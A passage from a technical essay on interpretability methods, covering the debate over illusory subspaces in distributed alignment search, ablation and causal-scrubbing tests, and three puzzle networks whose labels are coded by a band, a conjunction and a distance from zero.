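| Whole activation | (−1, −2, 1, 0) | −1 |

Only the vector (0, 0, 1, 1) hits the target, even though h4 is always zero and the output doesn't depend on h3. It hits the target for every possible pair, so testing on held-out pairs can't reveal the problem. Vectors that use only the first three units transfer at most 68% of the group signal if they move no noise.

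### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. It also found that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, which processes each position separately, contributes very little.

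They used distributed alignment search to look for this position signal in the 3,072 hidden units of that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on anything later. In the residual stream, every direction is read by at least one later component, so they counted a direction as read only if it lay in the 192 dimensions that three important heads use to compute their attention weights.

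The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each exchange removed on average, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. A share above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template.

| Exchange | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
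| MLP: learned vector | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP vector loses most of its effect without its unread part, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. Exchanging the MLP's whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream vector keeps nearly all its effect without its unread part. Its cosine with the gradient of the later heads' attention is 0.78, so it closely matches what those heads read.

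As a control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, repeated the search on the random layer's activations, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The new vector reduced the model's preference more than the original had. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the layer's position between the heads that send the signal and the heads that use it. They therefore expect most MLPs in such a position to contain a vector of this kind. Searching for a 100-dimensional subspace instead of a single vector gave similar results. Exchanging activations in that subspace removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% when the subspace's read and unread parts were treated separately.

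They also fitted vectors that make a larger model, GPT2-XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These worked too, but exchanging only the read part, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues show that an exchange along such a vector closely resembles a well-known way of editing facts, which adds a simple correction to an MLP's output matrix. That may explain why editing works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

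### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include all five inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real activations will nearly always vary along some unread directions, so a good vector may have an unread part too. In their view, the behaviour that Makelov and colleagues found reflects the network's geometry rather than a failure of the method.

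Their main example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h2 + h3. The natural choice of vector is (0, 0, 1), because x reaches the output through h3. Exchanging along (1, 1, 0) changes the output just as much, and Makelov and colleagues use that vector as their example of an illusory one. Wu and colleagues project the natural vector onto the readout vector (0, 2, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and find that an exchange with this part keeps only 20% of the effect. The test would therefore wrongly reject the natural vector. The same calculation gives 40% for (1, 1, 0), so the test ranks the illusory vector higher.

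However, the 20% depends on leaving the read part short, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would increase it. The read part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and exchanging along it has the full effect. The test still fails, because (1, 1, 0) has the same read part. A network with a single output has only one read direction, so the test can't distinguish any two vectors that have a component along it. When an MLP writes to 768 dimensions, the read parts can differ, as they did in GPT-2.

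Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments because the model gave the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% when they repeated the search in the residual stream. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that an intervention can remove a large share of a model's preference while hardly changing its behaviour, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true in general, but the change here was larger. GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Several heads contribute to the signal, so one component could matter without changing the answer by itself.

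Their criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each vector to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This supports only the hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer, and the vector would probably fail on other facts. The criticism affects the comparison with fact editing less, because an edit is supposed to change a single fact.

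The remaining disagreement is about which descriptions of a network count as real. Makelov and colleagues concede that (1, 1, 0) can take the place of the natural vector if someone rotates the toy network's hidden layer, and that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out. They consider such subspaces unlikely, partly because the cancelling would have to happen in so many layers, and partly because the random MLP contained such a vector too. They assume that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Someone who rejects that assumption can still believe the cancelling subspaces exist, but then has to accept them in a layer of random weights as well.

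### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest comparing a vector's effect with the effect of exchanging the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training and doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Learned vectors often have the larger effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark of language tasks, the median score of distributed alignment search is two to three times the score for the whole activation. The difference is smaller for the residual stream vector in GPT-2, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

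The reason is visible in the linear case. Let u be the readout vector and Δ the source's activation minus the base's. Exchanging the whole activation changes the output by u·Δ. Exchanging along a vector v of length one changes it by (u·v)(v·Δ). If θ is the angle between u and Δ, and v lies between them at an angle α from u, this product is

‖u‖‖Δ‖ cos α cos(θ − α) = ½‖u‖‖Δ‖ [cos θ + cos(2α − θ)].

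The effect is largest when α = θ/2, so the vector with the greatest effect lies halfway between the direction the later layers read and the direction in which the activations differ. Its effect is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times that of the whole activation. When θ is 90 degrees, the whole activation has no effect but the halfway vector still does. That vector is (a + b)/√2, the one Makelov and colleagues construct, so their example is the extreme case of a more general tendency.

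In the original three-unit layer, a base and a source with the same noise but different groups have Δ = (2, 0, 2) and u = (1, 0, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. The vector with the greatest effect is (0.92, 0, 0.38). Exchanging the component along this vector changes the output by 2.41, while exchanging the whole activation changes it by 2. The extra 0.41 comes from the vector's weight on h3, which the output doesn't depend on. Exchanging everything except the component along this vector would change the output by −0.41.

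Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, even in nonlinear networks. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP, the learned vector's effect is 46.7% and the whole activation's is −8%, so the rest would have an effect of about −55%.

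How far the learned vector's effect exceeds that of the whole activation depends on the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the answer has changed. When Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the search just before the output of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film-review task, the learned vector had 3.0 times the effect of the whole activation. If the search found the best possible vector, the linear formula would put u and Δ about 78 degrees apart. Replacing cross-entropy with a squared error that used the whole activation's effect as its target brought the learned effect close to that target across fourteen models.

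This complicates the advice of Makelov and colleagues to search in the residual stream. Searching there makes it harder to create a path around the edited layer, but a loss can still favour exaggerated effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites that advice to defend its own exchanges. It also gives a better reason, which is that its method chooses subspaces for their independence from one another and not for their effect on the output.

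### Maps that can fit anything

If a rotation fails to find a variable, the network might store it in a nonlinear form. A more flexible invertible map could find it, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, practically any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

The proof relies on a few conditions, two of which explain most of the result. First, different inputs must produce different activations, so a flexible map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variable. Second, each possible output must have some activation that leads to it, so after the exchange, the inverse map can choose one that gives the target output. The map therefore performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

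Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice. On the equality task, nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on small untrained networks. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. The equality network's first layer had looked easier to match than later layers when the maps were rotations, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

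Requiring a linear map prevents this kind of fitting, but it also misses variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They also report that the complexity needed for a perfect match falls as a language model trains. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one may therefore be informative even when the trained network's accuracy alone isn't.

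*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark based on the same kind of exchange, has the same problem. It compares methods for locating an algorithm's variables in language models. Distributed alignment search did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. This is good evidence that training with labels and targets helps to control a chosen variable. But the benchmark scores a method by whether an exchange changes the model's behaviour as expected, and distributed alignment search trains on nearly the same thing. Sparse autoencoders start at a disadvantage because they learn to reconstruct activations without any information about which variable matters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a later competition on the benchmark. Scores for the same methods on untrained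 models would show how much of that improvement comes from the maps.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even when a vector has a real effect on the output, other vectors can have the same effect. In 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner reported finding over 800 orthogonal vectors that each made a language model write code when added to its activations. If each vector were the model's own representation of "write code", the model would have more than 800 separate representations of it.

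A linear readout with weight vector u is a simple example of how so many vectors could work. Adding βv changes the output by β(u·v). If 800 orthogonal vectors have equal cosines with u, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, because the squared cosines add up to at most 1. Each vector then has to be at least 28 times as long as one along u to have the same effect. The method allows this because the researcher chooses β. A real language model isn't linear, and some of the vectors may work in different ways.

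Exchanging components removes the choice of β, but many vectors still produce the same change in output. In the three-unit layer, with the same Δ = (2, 0, 2), exchanging along (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (2, 1, 1) changes the output by exactly 2, as exchanging the whole activation does. So does every other vector (v1, v2, v3) with v1v3 = v2² + v3². Pairs with different noise distinguish some of these vectors, because exchanging along (1, 0, 0) brings over all the source's noise, while (1, 0, 1) brings over only half. The base and the source should therefore differ in more than the variable of interest, so that the loss can penalise a vector that carries over too much.

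### Checks on a vector found by its effect

Held-out pairs with new templates and names are still necessary, but they aren't enough. A researcher can also do the following:

1. Exchange the whole activation at the same layer and position. If it has much less effect than the learned vector, the rest of the activation normally opposes that vector, and the effect is a poor measure of what the layer contributes.
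2. Split the vector into a read and an unread part. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the read part is W⁺Wv, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, and the unread part is what remains.
3. Rescale both parts to length one and exchange along each. If the effect depends on having them together, it probably comes from a combination like (a + b)/√2.
4. Plot the projections of real inputs onto the read part. If the groups barely differ there but differ clearly along the unread part, the exchange is moving the activation to values that the network doesn't normally produce.
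5. Repeat the search with random weights, using the same pairs, number of dimensions, loss and number of restarts.

The split requires a matrix that the activation passes through before it reaches any later component, such as an MLP's output matrix. The residual stream has no such matrix, so the researcher has to decide which later components matter, and the quality of the result depends on that choice.

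If the researcher randomises only the layer being searched, as Makelov and colleagues did, a large effect shows that the layer's learned weights aren't needed for it. A high score after randomising the whole network shows that the search can produce the predicted behaviour from parts that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues tried this second test with networks that performed at chance on the equality task. The search's accuracy also stayed at chance for small hidden layers, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take the experiment as a sign that the method can't build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in large layers is evidence against this, and it makes a high score harder to trust in a wide layer than in a narrow one.

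## Three small networks examined in full

Three small networks built as puzzles show how a trained network can encode a label in ways that a single vector describes poorly. In the first, the label depends on whether the projection of the hidden activations onto one direction lies inside a band. In the second, it depends on whether projections onto two directions are both large, and in the third, on how far a projection is from zero. The analyses of the first two networks used principal components and fitted boundaries, not a gradient search for a separating vector, so what that search would have returned is an inference from their results.

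### A label coded by a band

Casper invented a rule that gives about half of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection the label 1 and the rest the label 0. He trained a small image classifier on these labels and challenged people to recover the rule from it. The classifier labels 95.58% of test images correctly. As a hint, he published one image of the digit 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved this puzzle in 2023. They started with the last hidden layer, which has 200 units and feeds two outputs. They subtracted one output's weights from the other's to get the readout vector. They then plotted the activations on their first two principal components, which accounted for about 90% of the variance, and the points formed a V. Images the network labels 0 lay at the corner, and those it labels 1 lay along both arms.

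The readout vector pointed along the V's axis, towards the corner, so the network's answer depends on how far an activation is from the corner and hardly at all on which arm it is on. Judging by the readout weights, every important unit pushes the answer towards class 1 when active. No unit detects class 0, which seems to be the network's default answer.

To find out what the arms meant, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated, for each unit, an input that strongly activates it. Most of the clear results looked like either a digit 1 or its photographic negative. The clue image was the outermost point on the right arm. The outermost real image on the left arm was a digit 0, which did not help explain the arm, but the negative of the clue image matched that arm's direction perfectly.

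They could then write down a rule. For an image with pixels x and a clue image with pixels c between 0 and 1, the similarity score is

Σ x(c − 0.5).

The label is 0 if the score lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and 1 otherwise. This rule matches the network on 96.2% of images. About 17,000 images score above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

Casper revealed the true rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It measures the distance between the image and the clue as the sum of their absolute pixel differences, and assigns label 1 to small and large distances and 0 to medium ones. The two rules are nearly the same. If all pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1 and every clue pixel is exactly 0 or 1, then |x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5), so the distance is a constant minus twice the similarity. A band of distances then corresponds to a band of similarities,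 and the rules differ only because some clue pixels are grey.

Let p be the activity of the units that detect the clue and q the activity of the units that detect its negative. Suppose that class 0 lies at (0, 0), with half of class 1 at (3, 0) and the other half at (0, 3). A search for one separating vector would return (1, 1), which separates the classes perfectly. Some vector must do this when the labels are the network's own answers, because the network's final step is linear. But the projection p + q is 3 at both (3, 0) and (0, 3), so you can't tell from the vector that class 1 contains two opposite kinds of image.

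The difference of means, (1.5, 1.5), doesn't help. Adding it to a class 0 activation changes the answer, but it moves the activation into the space between the arms, where no image lies. Looking at the images with the highest projections or plotting the principal components would reveal the two kinds.

A search restricted to the similarity axis would fail in a different way. A single threshold can separate the 17,000 images above the band from the rest, which labels about 46,000 of the 60,000 images (77%) correctly. A researcher could easily mistake this for a noisy but real separation, although it misses one of the two arms completely. A histogram of the projections, coloured by label, would show the mistake.

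### Why setting the units to zero failed

Setting the negative-image detectors to zero made the network label almost every image 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected that setting a group of detectors to zero would remove its effect, since a detector should be inactive unless its pattern is present. But these detectors contribute a negative value to the output difference when their pattern is absent, so replacing that value with zero raised the output.

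To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the output difference is P + Q + 1, and a positive result means class 1. The clue detectors contribute P, which is 0 at rest and 3 when active. The negative-image detectors contribute Q, which is −2 at rest and 1 when active.

| Image resembles | Normal output | Q set to zero | Q set to its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| the clue | 2 | 4 | 2 |
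| the negative | 2 | 1 | −1 |

All three images belong to class 1 when Q is zero. Lowering Q to its minimum changes the class of only the image that resembles the negative, which is the effect the ablation was meant to measure.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore replaced each unit's activation with the lowest value it takes on any image. They had sorted the 200 units into 48 clue detectors, 31 negative-image detectors and 121 units that do nothing. On images closer to the negative, ablating the negative-image detectors reduced agreement with the original labels to about 50%, and ablating the clue detectors had barely any effect. On images closer to the clue, the results were reversed. Without its detectors the network should answer 0 nearly every time, and about half of the images on each side have that label, so the 50% probably didn't come from guessing, although they call it random chance.

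### Swaps that should change nothing

Setting every unit in a group to the minimum at once is still artificial. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a test that uses only activations from real inputs. The researcher gives a hypothesis about which part of the network computes which step, which implies that certain activations can be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. If a part supposedly computes whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, its activation should be replaceable with one from any input. The test makes every kind of swap the hypothesis allows in the same run and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved.

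These swaps use the same operation as an interchange intervention. In distributed alignment search, the researcher predicts how the output will change, whereas here the researcher predicts that it will stay the same.

To test whether a part matters, Redwood Research prefers to replace its activation with one from a random input rather than with zero or an average. People who say that a part doesn't matter usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would tolerate any value there. The swap tests this because it keeps the part's usual range of values and breaks only its connection with the input.

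The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the danger of testing a module by setting it to zero. Its example is a network that normally uses two modules, M1 and M2. Training sometimes switched modules off, so the network also learned to use a backup, M3, whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero therefore activates M3, the output hardly changes, and M2 looks useless. Replacing M2's activation with its activation on another input doesn't activate M3, so the network makes errors, which shows that it was using M2.

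For the digit network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the activations of the 121 idle units with activations from random images. If an image was above the band, its clue detectors received activations from an image with a similar score. Otherwise, they received activations from any image in or below the band. The negative-image detectors followed the same rule with above and below reversed. With all these swaps, the network kept 93–94% of its labels, as long as the similar scores were within about 1% of each other.

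The missing 6–7% is about what to expect even if the account of the detectors is right, because the similarity rule disagrees with the network on 3.8% of images. A swap can change the label if the rule is wrong about either the original image or its replacement, so roughly 0.962² + 0.038², or 93%, of swaps should preserve the label.

Casper called the solution a clear win for this kind of analysis, but he regretted publishing the clue image. Someone else had used it to find the labelling rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. Finding the right rule is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden layer than the swaps are.

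### A label coded by a conjunction

Casper's second puzzle is the small transformer described earlier, which labels each pair of numbers X and Y as 0 or 1. His rule for the correct labels starts with a score that depends only on X and jumps irregularly from one value of X to the next. It then adds or subtracts points depending on which side of each of two curves and a straight line the pair is on. The label is 1 if the total isn't negative. On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, the labels form horizontal bars broken by curved boundaries. The network labels 98.6% of the pairs correctly.

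Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took the 128-number activations after the attention layer, just before the network's last nonlinear layer, and plotted them on their first two principal components. The pairs that the network labels 1 filled one corner of the plot, bounded by two straight lines. They fitted these lines and derived two directions from them, α and β. A rule that outputs 1 when the projections onto both directions pass their thresholds matches 97.4% of the full network's answers.

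A single separating vector can do quite well on such a layer. Suppose the two projections are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when both are positive. Always answering 0 is right 75% of the time. Answering 1 when the sum of the projections is above 2/3, and 0 otherwise, is right 91.7% of the time. A search would return something like α + β, with an accuracy well above that for shuffled labels, and the researcher might attribute the remaining 8.3% of cases to noise.

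These errors follow a pattern. One kind occurs when both projections are only slightly positive, and the other kind occurs when one projection is large and the other is slightly negative. Plotting the errors in two dimensions would show that the boundary between the groups has a corner, whereas the vector gives a straight boundary.

Searching one layer later would give a cleaner separation, but we would learn less from it because the network has by then merged the two conditions into one answer. A unit that computes max(0, α + β − 1) gives the conjunction of two yes/no values, coded as 1 and 0, because its output is positive only when both are 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the nonlinear layer does roughly this, and that a single straight boundary separates the labels after it.

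Neither direction corresponds to a named concept. If the attention weights stay fixed at their averages, the activation is a constant plus one contribution from X and one from Y. The projection onto α is then a(X) + b(Y), where a and b are lists with one entry for each number. The projection onto β has the same form. Combining the two resulting yes/no grids reproduces 97.9% of the answers of the network with fixed attention, and 91.5% of the full network's. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no formula for the entries in the lists, and describe the lists as a compressed form of memorisation.

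They tested the conjunction with swaps between inputs, using all 128 principal components.

| Components that receive values from other inputs | Score, full network |
|---|---|
| All except the first three | 99.3% |
| All except the first two | 97.1% |
| Also the first two, but only with values on the same side of the threshold | 94.1% |
| Also either of the first two with any value, if the other fails its threshold | 94.1% |

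Their post labels these scores as accuracy against Casper's true labels, with an expected maximum of 98.6%. But one score is 99.3%, so they more likely measure agreement with the network's own answers, which is how the post's summary describes them. Ignoring the third component lowers the score by about 2 points, and treating the two projections as yes/no values lowers it by another 3. The last row tests the conjunction itself, and the score there is no lower.

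The account can fail far from real activations. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors to the activations, the fitted lines still predicted the answers after small changes but not after large ones. The nonlinear layer only approximates a conjunction, and training did not require the approximation to hold for activations the data never produced.

### What 97.4% and 98.7% can decide

RGRGRG's rival account, in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, describes the network as colouring the rows of the grid, with red for 1 and blue for 0. Each row corresponds to one value of X, and its true labels are all one colour, change colour once, or change colour twice. RGRGRG argues that units in the nonlinear layer build these patterns from simple pieces. Four units reproduce 98.7% of the answers when everything else is set to zero. One colours the right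 part of a row red, one colours the whole row red, and the other two colour its left and right parts blue.

The higher score, 98.7% against 97.4%, is not a good reason to prefer this account. The two rules fail on 1.3% and 2.6% of the 12,769 pairs, so they can disagree on at most 3.9% of them, or about 500 pairs. The 98.7% may also be too high, because there are about 45 billion ways to choose four units out of 1,024, and RGRGRG scored the units on the same grid it used to choose them.

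The accounts also describe different layers, and both may be right. Each of RGRGRG's units applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted, so the units could be responding to α and β. RGRGRG later suggested a similar compromise, in which the network follows rules for colouring rows but uses interpolation to find the points where the colour changes.

RGRGRG points out that if the row account is right and the earlier one wrong, then the swap test has failed as a check. Redwood Research concedes that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that a layer "holds the answer" allows swaps of the whole activation between any two inputs with the same answer, and it scores 100% while explaining nothing. What a score shows therefore depends on how much the hypothesis allowed the researcher to swap. Heimersheim and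 Hobbhahn swapped all 128 components, which makes the 94.1% score good evidence that two yes/no values carry most of what the later layer needs. But their swaps started after the attention layer, so they didn't test how the network computes those values from X and Y, which is a large part of what RGRGRG tries to explain.

The row account explains the network's mistakes better than the first solution. Casper had complained that the first solution didn't explain why mistakes occur near the curved boundaries. RGRGRG found no mistakes in rows of one colour, some in rows with one colour change, and usually more in rows with two. Casper said this came a little closer to an answer.

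An edit could distinguish between the accounts only if they predict different outputs for it. Ablating RGRGRG's four units while keeping the other 1,020 would also be informative. RGRGRG reports that many other units resemble each of the four, so the network's answers may hardly change. In that case the four would be typical examples of what the layer does, but the network wouldn't depend on them in particular.

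### A label coded by distance from zero

A search would have found something in the first two networks, but it finds nothing in the third. This network, from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), predicts eight yes/no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a country. It feeds the output of a fixed language encoder through five further layers. In the second of these, which has 64 units, seven of the properties each have their own direction. Solvers had to find the eighth property and explain how the network represents it.

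One solver trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for each property and compared them by AUC (area under the curve), which is the same measure as the AUROC used earlier. It is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

The linear and nonlinear probes both had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven properties. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987. The layer therefore contained information about "country", but no weighted sum of its units could rank the sentences by that property.

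The solver then tested whether "country" was a logical combination of two other properties, but the best of 63 combinations matched it only 51.2% of the time. Assigning each sentence to the group with the nearer average activation was right 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because sentences that mention a country tended to have shorter vectors.

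A quadratic score, hᵀAh + w·h + b, was then fitted on the first eight principal components and had an AUC of 0.973. One eigenvector of A had an eigenvalue of −8.47, more than three times as large in magnitude as any other, so the score depended mainly on the squared projection onto one axis. That axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe for "food". By itself, the squared projection onto the food probe's vector predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were almost perfectly independent in the data, so a correlation between them can't explain this result.

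A simplified version shows how one axis can hold two independent labels. Let p be the projection onto the food axis.

| Sentence mentions | p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| food, no country | 2 | 4 |
| food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| a country, no food | −1 | 1 |
| neither | −2 | 4 |

The sign of p gives the food label, and its distance from zero gives the country label. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, ranking by p gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 for "country", while ranking by −p² gives 1. Accuracy can also be misleading, because answering "country" whenever p is below 1.5 is right for three of the four kinds, or 75%, even though ranking by p is no better than chance.

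In the simplified version, the two country groups have the same average, so the difference of means is zero. The gradient of the logistic loss at w = 0 is therefore also zero, and a gradient search that starts there doesn't move. Because the loss is convex, w = 0 is also its minimum. In real data, sampling error creates a small difference that the search can follow, but the vector it finds won't work on new sentences.

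A modified search could find the axis by using b − (w·h)² as the classifier's score instead of w·h + b. This score is high when w·h is near zero, and gradient descent adjusts w as before. The score isn't convex, so the search needs several restarts. The starting vector also can't be zero, because the gradient of (w·h)² is 2(w·h)h, which is zero there. With the sign reversed and a suitable centre, the same score would fit the digit network's similarity axis, but the transformer's conjunction needs two vectors.

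Another remedy is to search separately within the groups of a second label. In sentences that mention food, "country" lowers p from 2 to 1, and in the others it raises p from −2 to −1, so a linear probe works within either group. Another solver used this pattern and multiplied a projection by +1 or −1 according to the food label, which raised the linear probe's accuracy for "country" from 0.43 to 0.93.

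### Whether the classifier uses the distance

A third solver edited activations and found that the later layers use this distance. The solver had trained a probe to find the two-dimensional plane that best predicts "country". In that plane, sentences that mention a country lay near the centre and the rest lay further out, while the direction from the centre depended on food and sentiment. Moving sentences without a country towards the centre changed the network's "country" answer 82.1% of the time, and moving sentences with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The edits changed only 0.6–1.2% of the other seven answers.

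The same solver replaced every sentence's position in the plane with the average position, and accuracy for "country" fell to 50.1%. This drop doesn't establish that the edit removed the label. The average position probably lies near the centre, which this network classifies as "country", so the edited network may have predicted "country" for nearly every sentence. The average is not a neutral replacement here, just as zero was not in the digit network. A better test would give each sentence the position of another sentence chosen at random.

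The linear probe's failure is also confined to one layer. Probes for "country" were 99% accurate one layer earlier and 96% accurate one layer later. The layer's units replace negative sums with zero, and 53 of the 64 sums were negative for nearly every sentence. Those 53 held almost all of the linear signal for "country", so zeroing them removed that signal but left the distance code. The next layer can recover a linear signal from the distance with a few units whose weights point in different directions. In the simplified version, max(0, p − 1) + max(0, −p − 1) is 1 for sentences without a country and 0 for sentences with one.

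So a failed search shows at most that no single weighted sum of a layer's activations reveals the label. The layer may still contain the information, and the network may still use it. BlueDot's network is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary networks, because BlueDot made it for a puzzle about nonlinear representation.

The puzzle's last task was to train a network with an even stranger code. In one entry, three other properties of the sentence together select one of eight units, and the selected unit stores the "country" label. The network predicted "country" with 98.9% accuracy, but a linear probe on the whole layer reached only 63.6%. A quadratic probe reached about 99%. Setting the eight units to a neutral value reduced the network's accuracy to 50.3%, so the network did depend on them.
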